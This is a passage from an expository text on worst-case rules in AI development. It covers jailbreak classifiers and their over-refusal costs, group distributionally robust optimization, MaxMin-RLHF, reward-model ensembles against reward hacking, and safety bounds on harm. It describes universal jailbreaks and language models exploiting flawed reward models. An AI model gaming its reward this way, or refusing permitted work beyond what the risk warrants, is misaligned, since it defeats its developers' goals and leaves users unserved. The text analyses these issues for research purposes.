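The defender's best reply is that a single success may lead to a catastrophe, such as a chemical attack on a city, that society can't absorb the way a bank absorbs some fraud. This is a strong argument, but it doesn't require a special rule for the worst case. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a user the equivalent of 10 dollars, and that without classifiers every million conversations carry a one-in-a-million chance of enabling such an attack. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, the refusals cost at most 5,000 dollars per million conversations. If the classifiers remove the risk, expected value alone justifies them when the attack would do more than 5 billion dollars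 of damage, which the deaths of thousands of people would easily exceed. At the prototype's refusal rate of 44 per cent, the damage would have to exceed 4.4 trillion dollars. To justify releasing the prototype, someone would have to assume a higher probability or a larger disaster, or give the worst case extra weight.

The definition of a successful attack also matters. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a single forbidden answer rarely gets anyone through all of them. In their example of a 50-step process, someone using an unguarded model has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step. If the classifiers lower that to an average of 77 per cent, the chance of completing all 50 falls by a factor of tens of thousands. The calculation is only an illustration, since real steps aren't independent and people can recover from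 mistakes, but it shows why the developers don't treat every bad answer as a catastrophe.

Perfect protection is probably unattainable. Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust", and experts working outside their contest found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and much effort. The software developer Willison notes that Anthropic still reports no universal jailbreaks against its later model Claude Mythos. But if a determined enough attacker can break every usable system, the worst case is the same for all of them, and the worst-case rule gives no reason to prefer one over another. Developers compare how many hours or attempts it takes to break each system, which is a way of estimating how likely a break is.

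The reply fails for minor harms. Suppose the same kind of classifier screens for help with cheating on homework. A million conversations contain 200 attempts, each of which would do 20 dollars of harm if it succeeded, and the classifier stops 95 per cent of the attempts. It prevents 3,800 dollars of harm, and its wrongful refusals cost up to 5,000 dollars. Students may try as persistently as any other attacker to get around the classifier, so it still makes sense to test it on the worst prompts they could find. But the harm from each success is small, so the developer can't justify refusing harmless requests as a way to prevent a catastrophe.

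## Distributionally robust optimization: the worst population and the worst-off group

Adversarial training guards against inputs chosen to make a system fail. A developer may also worry that the mix of people and requests a system encounters will differ from the mix in its training data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prepares for this by training for the worst mix in an uncertainty set. Developers also use DRO for a different purpose, to prioritize a group that a system serves badly, even when they know exactly how large the group is.

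### How far the population may shift

In many versions, the uncertainty set contains every distribution Q within a radius δ of the training distribution P, so the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, D(Q \,\|\, P) \le \delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta, z)]$$

With a radius of zero, the objective is the ordinary average loss. A larger radius lets the adversary put more weight on the cases the model handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, note that a very small radius mainly keeps a model from overfitting its training sample, while a large one can train it for populations that are unlikely to occur.

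The measure of distance, D, matters as much as the radius. Under the KL divergence and other f-divergences, the adversary can only make existing cases more or less common. Under the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, the adversary can also alter the cases, much as an attacker does in adversarial training.

Reweighting existing cases achieves little for classifiers. If the adversary can at most double the weight of any case, a classifier that is wrong on 10 per cent of cases has a worst error rate of 20 per cent, and one that is wrong on 15 per cent has a worst rate of 30 per cent. The adversary can only move weight from right answers to wrong ones, so the worst rate depends only on the ordinary rate, and the first classifier is better on both. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*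 that this holds for f-divergences in general, as long as the worst rate stays below 100 per cent.

In practice, engineers train classifiers on smoother losses because error counts are hard to minimize directly. Hu and colleagues showed that DRO then amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without generally making it more robust to a changed population. (When the task is to predict a quantity, engineers can train and test on the same loss, so DRO can protect against such a change, but outliers remain a problem.) They proposed restricting the adversary by assuming that the population can shift only in certain structured ways.

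### Training for the worst group

Group DRO does this by dividing the training data into groups and letting the adversary change only their shares. The loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_g}\,[\ell(\theta, z)]$$

Here P_g is the distribution of cases within group g.

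Suppose a developer must set a single level of caution θ for a chatbot. Nine tenths of users want a level of 0 and one tenth want 1, and each user's loss is the square of the distance between θ and the level they want. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0.1, where each majority user has a loss of 0.01 and each minority user has a loss of 0.81.

Group DRO gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

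1. Find the model with the lowest weighted loss.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η sets the size of the step.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

With η = 1 and weights that start at the groups' real shares, the first rounds go like this:

| Round | Minority's weight | Level of caution | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
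| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The minority's weight grows until the two losses are equal. The average loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and each unit of loss removed from the minority adds about 3.9 units to the majority.

Retraining a large network in every round would take too long. Sagawa and colleagues therefore alternate small steps on the parameters with small steps on the weights, which slows training by less than 5 per cent.

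### A network that has memorized its training data

Their tests used tasks in which a shortcut usually works. In one, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, so the model could do well by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

At first, group DRO helped much less than hoped. On a second task, telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1 per cent with or without it. The network had learned nearly every training example in every group and failed only on new photographs. Even the worst group's training loss was therefore close to zero, which left the algorithm almost nothing to correct.

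DRO began to work once the network was strongly regularized, meaning that a penalty on large parameters or early stopping limited how closely it could fit the training data. On the hair task with a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy was 37.8 per cent with ordinary training and 86.7 per cent with DRO.

The next table gives their results after a wider search over settings, with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second. The middle method draws equally often from every group and does not adjust to the losses. In the third task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

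| Task | Ordinary training | Equal weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

DRO gained 41 points on the worst group and lost only two on average, but the worst group can be very small. Blond men made up 0.85 per cent of the celebrity training photographs. If they were the worst group under ordinary training and were equally rare in the test set, DRO caused up to seven extra mistakes on other people for each mistake it avoided on blond men.

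The sentence task also suggests that a pessimistic objective is not always equivalent to an ordinary average under more pessimistic odds. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the losses are convex, meaning roughly that they have a single valley, minimizing a weighted average with some fixed set of weights gives the same model as DRO. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so such weights may not exist.

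### Insurance and priority

One reason the developer of the chatbot might choose a caution level of 0.5 is that the mix of users could change after launch. At 0.5 the average loss is 0.25 whatever the mix, so the choice protects against any change. But protection against every possible mix is rarely necessary. If the minority's share could rise to 20 per cent at most, a level of 0.2 minimizes the worst average loss. If the logs show that the share is steady at 10 per cent, the risk of a changing mix no longer supports any level above 0.1.

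Another reason is that minority users are badly served, and the developer thinks people who are worse off have a stronger claim to improvement. Their claim is just as strong if the developer knows that they are exactly 10 per cent of users. But the developer needs a moral argument for why it should outweigh the losses of nine times as many people. Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about this, and uncertainty about next year's users can't settle it. A good moral argument for helping the minority also gives no reason to think that their share will grow.

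Research papers often give both reasons together. Sagawa and colleagues write that poor accuracy on some groups is a problem when it is inequitable or when a model relies on a shortcut that may stop working. The formula is the same in both cases, but the groups can differ, and for insurance they don't have to consist of people. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) apply their version of the algorithm to bicycle rentals grouped by season and internet traffic grouped by protocol, as well as to data about people.

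A high loss alone does not give a group a claim to priority. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, distinguish groups for which a model performs worse from groups that are disadvantaged in society, although the two often overlap. Group DRO does not separate the two kinds of group. In the hair test it may have helped blond male celebrities the most, and few people would say justice required this.

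### Who counts as a group

Suppose that 90 per cent of the chatbot's users want a caution level of 0, 9 per cent want 1 and 1 per cent want 2. The developer can still divide them in several ways:

| Groups | Level chosen | Loss of the 90% | Loss of the 9% | Loss of the 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions, all with the same mix | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 3.57 |
| Those who want 0, and everyone else | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 1.99 |
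| One group for each level | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If every region has the same mix of users, the maximum over regions equals the ordinary average, and group DRO protects nobody in particular. Making the 1 per cent a separate group nearly triples the majority's loss compared with the second row. Neither the users nor the formula changed, so the developer who drew up the list of groups decided whom to protect.

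Splitting a group can only raise the highest group loss or leave it the same. If every person is a separate group, the highest group loss is the highest individual loss, which is the plain worst case. A large group's average can hide high losses for some of its members, so Diana and colleagues allow overlapping groups, such as women, Black people and Black women. But a small group provides little data for estimating its error. Diana and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between training error and error on new cases, and that bound depends largely on the size of the smallest group.

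Sagawa and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups. On the bird task, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7. When they set the term too high, small groups gained at the expense of larger ones. Setting a parameter that looks like a statistical correction can therefore also determine which groups get priority.

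Whether groups are defined partly by the correct label also matters. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a fairness toolkit, describes cases in which an ordinary model already has the lowest possible worst-group loss, so minimax training produces an indistinguishable result. Minimax training can still make a difference when groups are defined partly by the label, such as "sick women" and "healthy women". A more sensitive screening test catches more sick women but also falsely alarms more healthy women, so the two groups' interests conflict.

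### Raters who disagree

Developers usually adapt language models to human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

A single reward model averages over people who disagree. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested this with two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equally large, one reward model predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 72 per cent of the first group's choices and 42 per cent of the second's, which is worse than chance. They also proved a lower bound on how far a model trained on one reward falls short of what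 a group wants. The bound is higher for groups that are smaller or have more distinctive preferences.

Their alternative has three steps:

1. Fix the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on its own raters, and repeat until the groups settle.
3. In each round of training, find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the language model in that group's favour, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

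In one test, GPT-4 judged answers according to each group's preferences. The MaxMin-RLHF model beat the starting model 57.5 per cent of the time for one group and 60.0 per cent for the other. A model trained on a single reward, with one group's raters outnumbering the other's ten to one, scored 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. This comparison favours MaxMin-RLHF, which was trained on equal numbers of raters from each group. With equal numbers, the single-reward model scored 56.0 and 52.0 per cent. The tests used only 50 prompts, so the eight-point gap for the second group could well be chance, although MaxMin-RLHF scored higher than this fairer baseline for both groups in all three pairs tested.

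The third step also contains a judgment that is easy to miss. A reward model predicts choices from the difference between two answers' rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Adding 5 to every reward for one group leaves all these probabilities unchanged, but that group may no longer have the lowest reward. The raters' choices therefore can't show which group is least satisfied. Someone has to decide where zero lies on each group's scale, perhaps by setting the starting model's reward to zero for every group. People who were never asked to rate anything aren't in any group.

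Other researchers apply group DRO to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) warns that minimizing the worst group's loss can harm average performance, and offers a compromise:

$$(1-\chi) \times \text{average loss} \;+\; \chi \times \text{worst group's loss}$$

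The value of χ does not directly show how much the rule favours the worst group. In the first chatbot example, where 90 per cent of users want a caution level of 0 and 10 per cent want 1, a χ of 0.25 gives a level of 0.325. Any χ above about 0.44 gives 0.5, the same as the pure worst-case rule. A developer who sets χ to 0.5 and reports an even compromise has therefore given the worst group as much as the pure worst-case rule would.

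### Protection against changing preferences

In 2025 and 2026, researchers have also applied DRO to preferences to protect against shifts in them. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) note that preferences differ between regions and demographic groups and change over time, while training data stay fixed. They built two versions of DPO, one with a Wasserstein uncertainty set and one with a KL set, and reported much better results when preferences shifted.

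Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use three separate radii. They limit how far the shares of groups can change, how far the prompts within a group can change, and what fraction ρ of the raters' choices could have gone the other way. The last has a simple solution. Let m be the margin by which the model favours the chosen answer, so that the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Reversing the choice adds exactly m to this loss, so for a positive margin the worst case is

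$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) + \rho\, m$$

Its minimum is at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ) when ρ is below 0.5. There, the model assigns a probability of 1 − ρ to the chosen answer being the preferred one. With ρ at 0.05, training aims for 95 per cent confidence in each comparison, whereas ordinary DPO keeps pushing towards certainty. With ρ at 0.5 or above, the best margin is zero and the model learns nothing from the raters.

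Jian and Yang tested the method on two small language models, shifting groups, prompts and preferences together. On the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, accuracy on the worst group was 76.4 per cent with ordinary DPO, 76.1 with protection against group shifts alone, 78.8 with Xu and colleagues' Wasserstein method and 79.9 with protection against all three shifts. The full method also raised average accuracy from 82.6 to 85.3 per cent. On the larger model, however, the Wasserstein method did worse than ordinary DPO on the worst group, at 81.2 against 82.6 per cent.

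Group protection alone made little difference in these tests, but in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023), methods based on group DRO outperformed the standard RLHF algorithm. In both studies, an algorithm inferred the groups. Jian and Yang's groups were six clusters of similar texts, so a better result for the worst cluster may show that a model handles change, but not that it treats anyone more fairly.

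### Levelling down

Much work on fair machine learning aims at equality between groups instead of the best result for the worst-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that developers can reach equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone, which philosophers call levelling down.

Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can first reclassify some Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without helping any Black patients. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from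 two popular fairness toolkits, the gaps narrowed partly because results for the better-served group got worse.

Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that levelling down can sometimes serve a further purpose. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, once stopped issuing marriage licences to all couples while a court considered same-sex marriage, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. A developer might similarly withhold a model's full accuracy from everyone until its owner improves it for a neglected group. But fairness researchers rarely offer such a reason, and Mittelstadt and colleagues say that levelling down is usually unintentional and unnoticed.

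The objection has less force against minimax. Diana and colleagues point out that in a minimax solution no group has a higher error than it would have if all groups' errors were equal. They used arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to compare how well the two approaches predict who will reoffend within two years. The minimax model's error rates ranged from about 29.5 to 32.5 per cent across groups defined by race and sex. Every group did worse under the equal-error model, with rates of 38 to 39 per cent.

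Minimax alone doesn't rule out levelling down, however. Suppose no model can bring the worst group's loss below 5. Minimax then ranks a model that gives everyone else a loss of 1 equal to a model that gives everyone a loss of 5. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) excludes the second model by considering only models that can't be improved for one group without harming another. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks ties by minimizing the second-highest group error, then the third-highest, and so on. Diana and colleagues choose the tied model with the lowest overall error.

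These repairs prevent pointless harm but still allow a large loss for most people in exchange for a tiny gain for the worst group, so Harsanyi's objection to the difference principle still applies. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer a minimum standard for every group, such as requiring a screening system to catch at least a certain share of cancers. Developers then have no reason to make results worse for a group already above the minimum, unless this is necessary to help another group reach it. Mittelstadt and colleagues stress that the right minimum is a moral question, which developers shouldn't decide by mathematical convenience.

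Diana and colleagues' experiments illustrate how much a strict limit can raise the overall error rate. The Broward County model with the lowest overall error wrongly predicted reoffending for about 37 per cent of the people in one group who did not reoffend. Limiting such mistakes to 5 per cent in every group gave an overall error rate of 39 per cent. Allowing none raised it to 44 per cent, and a model can avoid all such mistakes by predicting that nobody will reoffend.

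## Pessimism about what the reward should be

MaxMin-RLHF protects groups that a single reward model would neglect, but it assumes each group's reward model is accurate. A reward model is an estimate learned from a limited number of comparisons, and a language model trained to score well on it tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. A common remedy is to lower an answer's score when it may be too high, and some methods go further and assume the worst reward that fits the evidence.

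### Why the highest score is too high

The simplest way to optimize a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and the errors are zero on average. An answer is more likely to win if its error is positive, so the winner's score is usually too high. This is the optimizer's curse. When quality and errors follow bell curves, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives its average size as

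$$\sqrt{V(1-\rho)}\; m_n$$

V is the variance of the errors, ρ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true quality, and m_n is the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. If quality and error each have a variance of 1, the winner's score is about 1.1 too high with 10 answers and 2.3 too high with 1,000. In this example the winner's true quality rises by the same amounts, so more sampling still helps, but only half of the gain in score is a gain in quality.

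Selection can also make a harmful change look useful. In an example from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a change makes a system worse by 1 point, and a test measures its effect with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 point. A developer who adopts the change only if it seems to help will adopt it about 16 per cent of the time. In those cases, the test shows an average improvement of about half a point.

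Choosing from more answers can eventually lower quality if the reward model is least accurate on unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model solve school mathematics problems and let a reward model choose among up to 512 answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. A reward model with high average accuracy can still have this problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a predictive model that is accurate on average but whose top recommendation achieves nothing, because the model is wrong near the extreme it recommends.

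### Three ways to combine reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, disagreement between them can reveal an overrated answer. Developers call such a collection an ensemble. Suppose three reward models score two answers, and the developer considers the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus half the variance:

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
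|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 9, 8, 4 | 7 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Short | 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |

The mean picks the long answer, and the other two rules pick the short one. The variance rule would also pick the long answer if the multiplier were below 0.25 instead of 0.5. With a multiplier of 1, it gives the long answer a value of 2.3, which is lower than any of the three scores.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from the exponential objective with a KL penalty, applied to the k scores r₁ to r_k:

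$$-\beta \log\Big(\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

This approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks towards zero. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β from the mean gives an approximation, which is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. For the two answers above, the choice switches to the short one when β falls below about 2.1. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to a number that developers already use to limit how far training moves a language model from its starting point. They concede that the two numbers serve different purposes and need not match. Starting from a different assumption, they derive the same formula with its signs reversed, so that disagreement raises an answer's reward. Uncertainty about the reward is therefore not enough by itself to justify a penalty.

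As with MaxMin-RLHF, the minimum also depends on where zero lies on each reward model's scale, which raters' comparisons don't determine. If the third reward model's scores were both 5 points higher, the minimum would be 8 for the long answer and 6 for the short one, so the rule would pick the long answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by training their reward models to keep the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

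### What ensembles fixed in 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment and trained ensembles of five smaller reward models to imitate it. The smaller models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. In some tests they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree.

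With the 44-million-parameter reward models and up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles beat single reward models by up to about 30 per cent, or 75 per cent with the mislabelled data. Averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimization on the mislabelled data, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only with a small added penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably worsened the results.

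Eisenstein and colleagues reached less optimistic conclusions using human preference data. Their reward models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. In some ensembles, all five members shared the same pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, while in others each member was pretrained separately. For the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than one from the unoptimized language model.

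| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean, shared pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean, separate pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Minimum, separate pretraining | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The mean did better than the minimum here, though with the smallest reward models the minimum was slightly ahead on summaries.

They also measured directly how much selection favors a reward model's errors. When they used one of the largest reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, its average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models with different pretraining scored the chosen summaries at only 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the reward model used to choose them.

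Neither this comparison nor an ensemble can detect errors that all the reward models share. If all five models overrate lists, their lowest score is still too high. Lists appeared in about 8 per cent of replies in the human data, but in about half after training on an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble removes independent errors but converges on any bias its members share. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model. In Hansen and Sargent's terms, an ensemble helps with ambiguity between its members but not with a flaw they all share.

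### The worst reward that fits the evidence

Later methods use sources of uncertainty other than the ensemble. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) optimizes the worst-case reward within a confidence region around the fitted reward model. Yu and colleagues instead penalize unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, then subtract a penalty from the reward where the prediction is poor. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised accuracy on the school problems from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent. On the harder reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 1.7 to 11.0 per cent, but choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model reached 22.1 per cent.

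Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a system's existing behaviour. They assume that under this behaviour the measured reward, called the proxy, has a correlation of r with the intended reward. After rescaling, so that both rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the existing behaviour, any intended reward that fits is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times something uncorrelated with it. An adversary chooses the uncorrelated part to do as much damage as possible to the new behaviour π. With R for the proxy and χ² for a measure of how far π departs from the existing behaviour, the worst average reward is

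$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]^2}$$

Suppose the new behaviour gains 1 on the proxy and χ² is 2. The worst case is 0.46 when the correlation r is 0.9 and −0.37 when r is 0.5. Keeping the existing behaviour always gives 0, so the worst-case rule permits the change only if r is above about 0.71. The correlation puts no limit on how bad the intended reward could be in situations that never arise under the existing behaviour.

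Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks and a language model. The table compares it with ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes departures from existing behaviour. Scores are for the intended reward, which was not available to the algorithm in training. The last column lists the tested values of r that led to an improvement on existing behaviour.

| Task | Existing behaviour | ORPO | Worst-case method | Values of r that helped |
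|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | not given |

Liu and colleagues' worst-case method improved on existing behaviour in all five tasks but beat ORPO in only two. The comparison favours ORPO because it used the setting that did best on the intended reward, and a developer wouldn't know which setting that was. The worst-case method had much better worst cases than ORPO, but they were still negative in the four control tasks, from about −1.4 in the tomato task to −268 in the traffic task. The formula gives existing behaviour a worst case of exactly 0, so a developer who strictly followed the worst-case rule would have rejected the new behaviour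 in all four tasks, although it raised the intended reward in each.

No single value of r helped in all four control tasks. If r is too low, training guards against far-fetched rewards, and if it is too high, training relies too much on the proxy. Liu and colleagues write that there is no principled method for choosing r.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets to mention lava in her reward and tests it on maps that have none. A reward that punishes lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot can't infer from her choice how she feels about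 lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the training maps. Let w be the weights that the intended reward gives to features such as grass or distance, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that the stated reward w̃ produces in training. Then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \;\propto\; e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}}$$

where β is larger for more competent designers. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible intended reward. The robot draws a sample W of weights from these probabilities and takes the route ξ, with features φ(ξ), that does best under the worst of them:

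$$\max_\xi \; \min_{w \in W} \; w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

In the simpler simulations, the robot reliably avoided lava that its designer had never mentioned. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid an unforeseen pot of gold for the same reason. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important way to use the robot's uncertainty.

They also found that the worst case depends on an arbitrary reference point. Suppose nine sampled rewards make a shortcut 10 units better than the usual road, and one makes it 1 unit worse. If the road counts as 0 under every reward, the shortcut's worst value is −1 and the robot takes the road. If the shortcut counts as 0, the road's worst value is −10 and the robot takes the shortcut. In their tests, average behaviour on the training maps worked best as the reference point, though they suspect the right one varies with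 the situation. Minimax regret doesn't need a reference point, because it uses only the differences between routes under each reward. In this example it picks the shortcut, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 10 for the road.

### The most alarming plausible hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply pessimism to the probability of harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their hypotheses can differ about what counts as harm and how the world works. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If even the most alarmed member considers an action safe enough, it is safe enough under the correct theory too.

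Taken literally, this would let any crank veto any action, so the committee has to exclude theories that the data make implausible. Bengio and colleagues rank theories by their probability given the data. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are three:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm it predicts |
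|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 70% | 0.1% |
| Uneasy | 25% | 1% |
| Alarming | 5% | 40% |

The average chance of harm is 2.3 per cent. When α is 0.04, the bound takes the alarming theory into account and is 40 per cent. Raising α to 0.1 excludes that theory and lowers the bound to 1 per cent, which is less cautious than using the average.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory always remains under consideration if α is below δ times that theory's probability before any data. If that initial probability was 1 in 1,000 and the developer wants 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.00005. The developer can't calculate this limit exactly without knowing which theory is true, and setting α very low also keeps many alarming theories under consideration.

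Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options and the game explodes if a reward is too high. With α near 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so explosions were few and reward was low. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Middling values worked about as well as the plain average. They list limiting overcaution among their open questions. Someone also has to choose the highest acceptable risk. When the limit was 10 per cent a turn, even a rule that used the true theory allowed many explosions, since 25 turns at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of at least one.

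### Correcting a bias and assuming the worst

Since selection favours positive errors, anyone who wants good answers on average should correct for those errors. If all scores are equally reliable, the correction pulls them towards the average by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. If some scores are less reliable than others, the ranking can change. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that an answer with score s and error variance v has an expected quality of s/(1 + v). A typical answer with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 then has an expected quality of 1.6, while an unusual answer with a score of 3 and an error variance of 4 has only 0.6. Someone who cares only about expected quality would therefore choose the typical answer, without any aversion to risk or ambiguity.

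But this correction raises low scores as well as lowering high ones. If the typical answer scores −1 and the unusual one −3, their expected qualities are −0.8 and −0.6, so the unusual answer is the better choice. A penalty for uncertainty would lower the unusual answer's score further. Taking the minimum also becomes more pessimistic as an ensemble grows. If the errors are independent, the lowest of 5 scores is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the truth, and the lowest of 20 about 1.9, although 20 reward models provide more evidence than 5.

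Where developers can check answers, they can measure how large a penalty should be. Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's weight on the school problems from 0, which uses only the reward model, to 1, which uses only the penalty. With 512 answers, accuracy was 71.2 per cent at a weight of 0, 76.0 at 0.4, 81.0 at 0.8 and 79.8 at 1. A developer who cares only about average accuracy would choose a weight of about 0.8 for these problems and 1 for the harder tasks, where the penalty alone did best.

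Data can also narrow the set of plausible rewards. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of actions for which the developer knows the intended reward. If 100 such actions show a correlation of 0.5, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. In the traffic task, some values in that range improved on existing behaviour and others made it worse. More data would shrink the interval, but somebody would still have to choose between 95 and 99 per cent confidence, a point Rudner made about significance levels.

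When advice takes years to show its effects, developers may have no answers they can check and no sample of intended rewards. Without either, they can't tell how much of a penalty corrects for selection and how much reflects their own dislike of risk.

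## Pessimism about the environment: the worst value and the worst regret

A developer may know exactly what a system should achieve but not what environment it will operate in. Pessimism about the environment takes at least two forms. One judges a system by its lowest score in any environment. The other judges it by its largest regret in any environment, where regret is the gap between the system's score and the best score possible in that environment. Training on one of these measures can succeed where training on the other fails completely.

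### A mouse that learns the wrong goal

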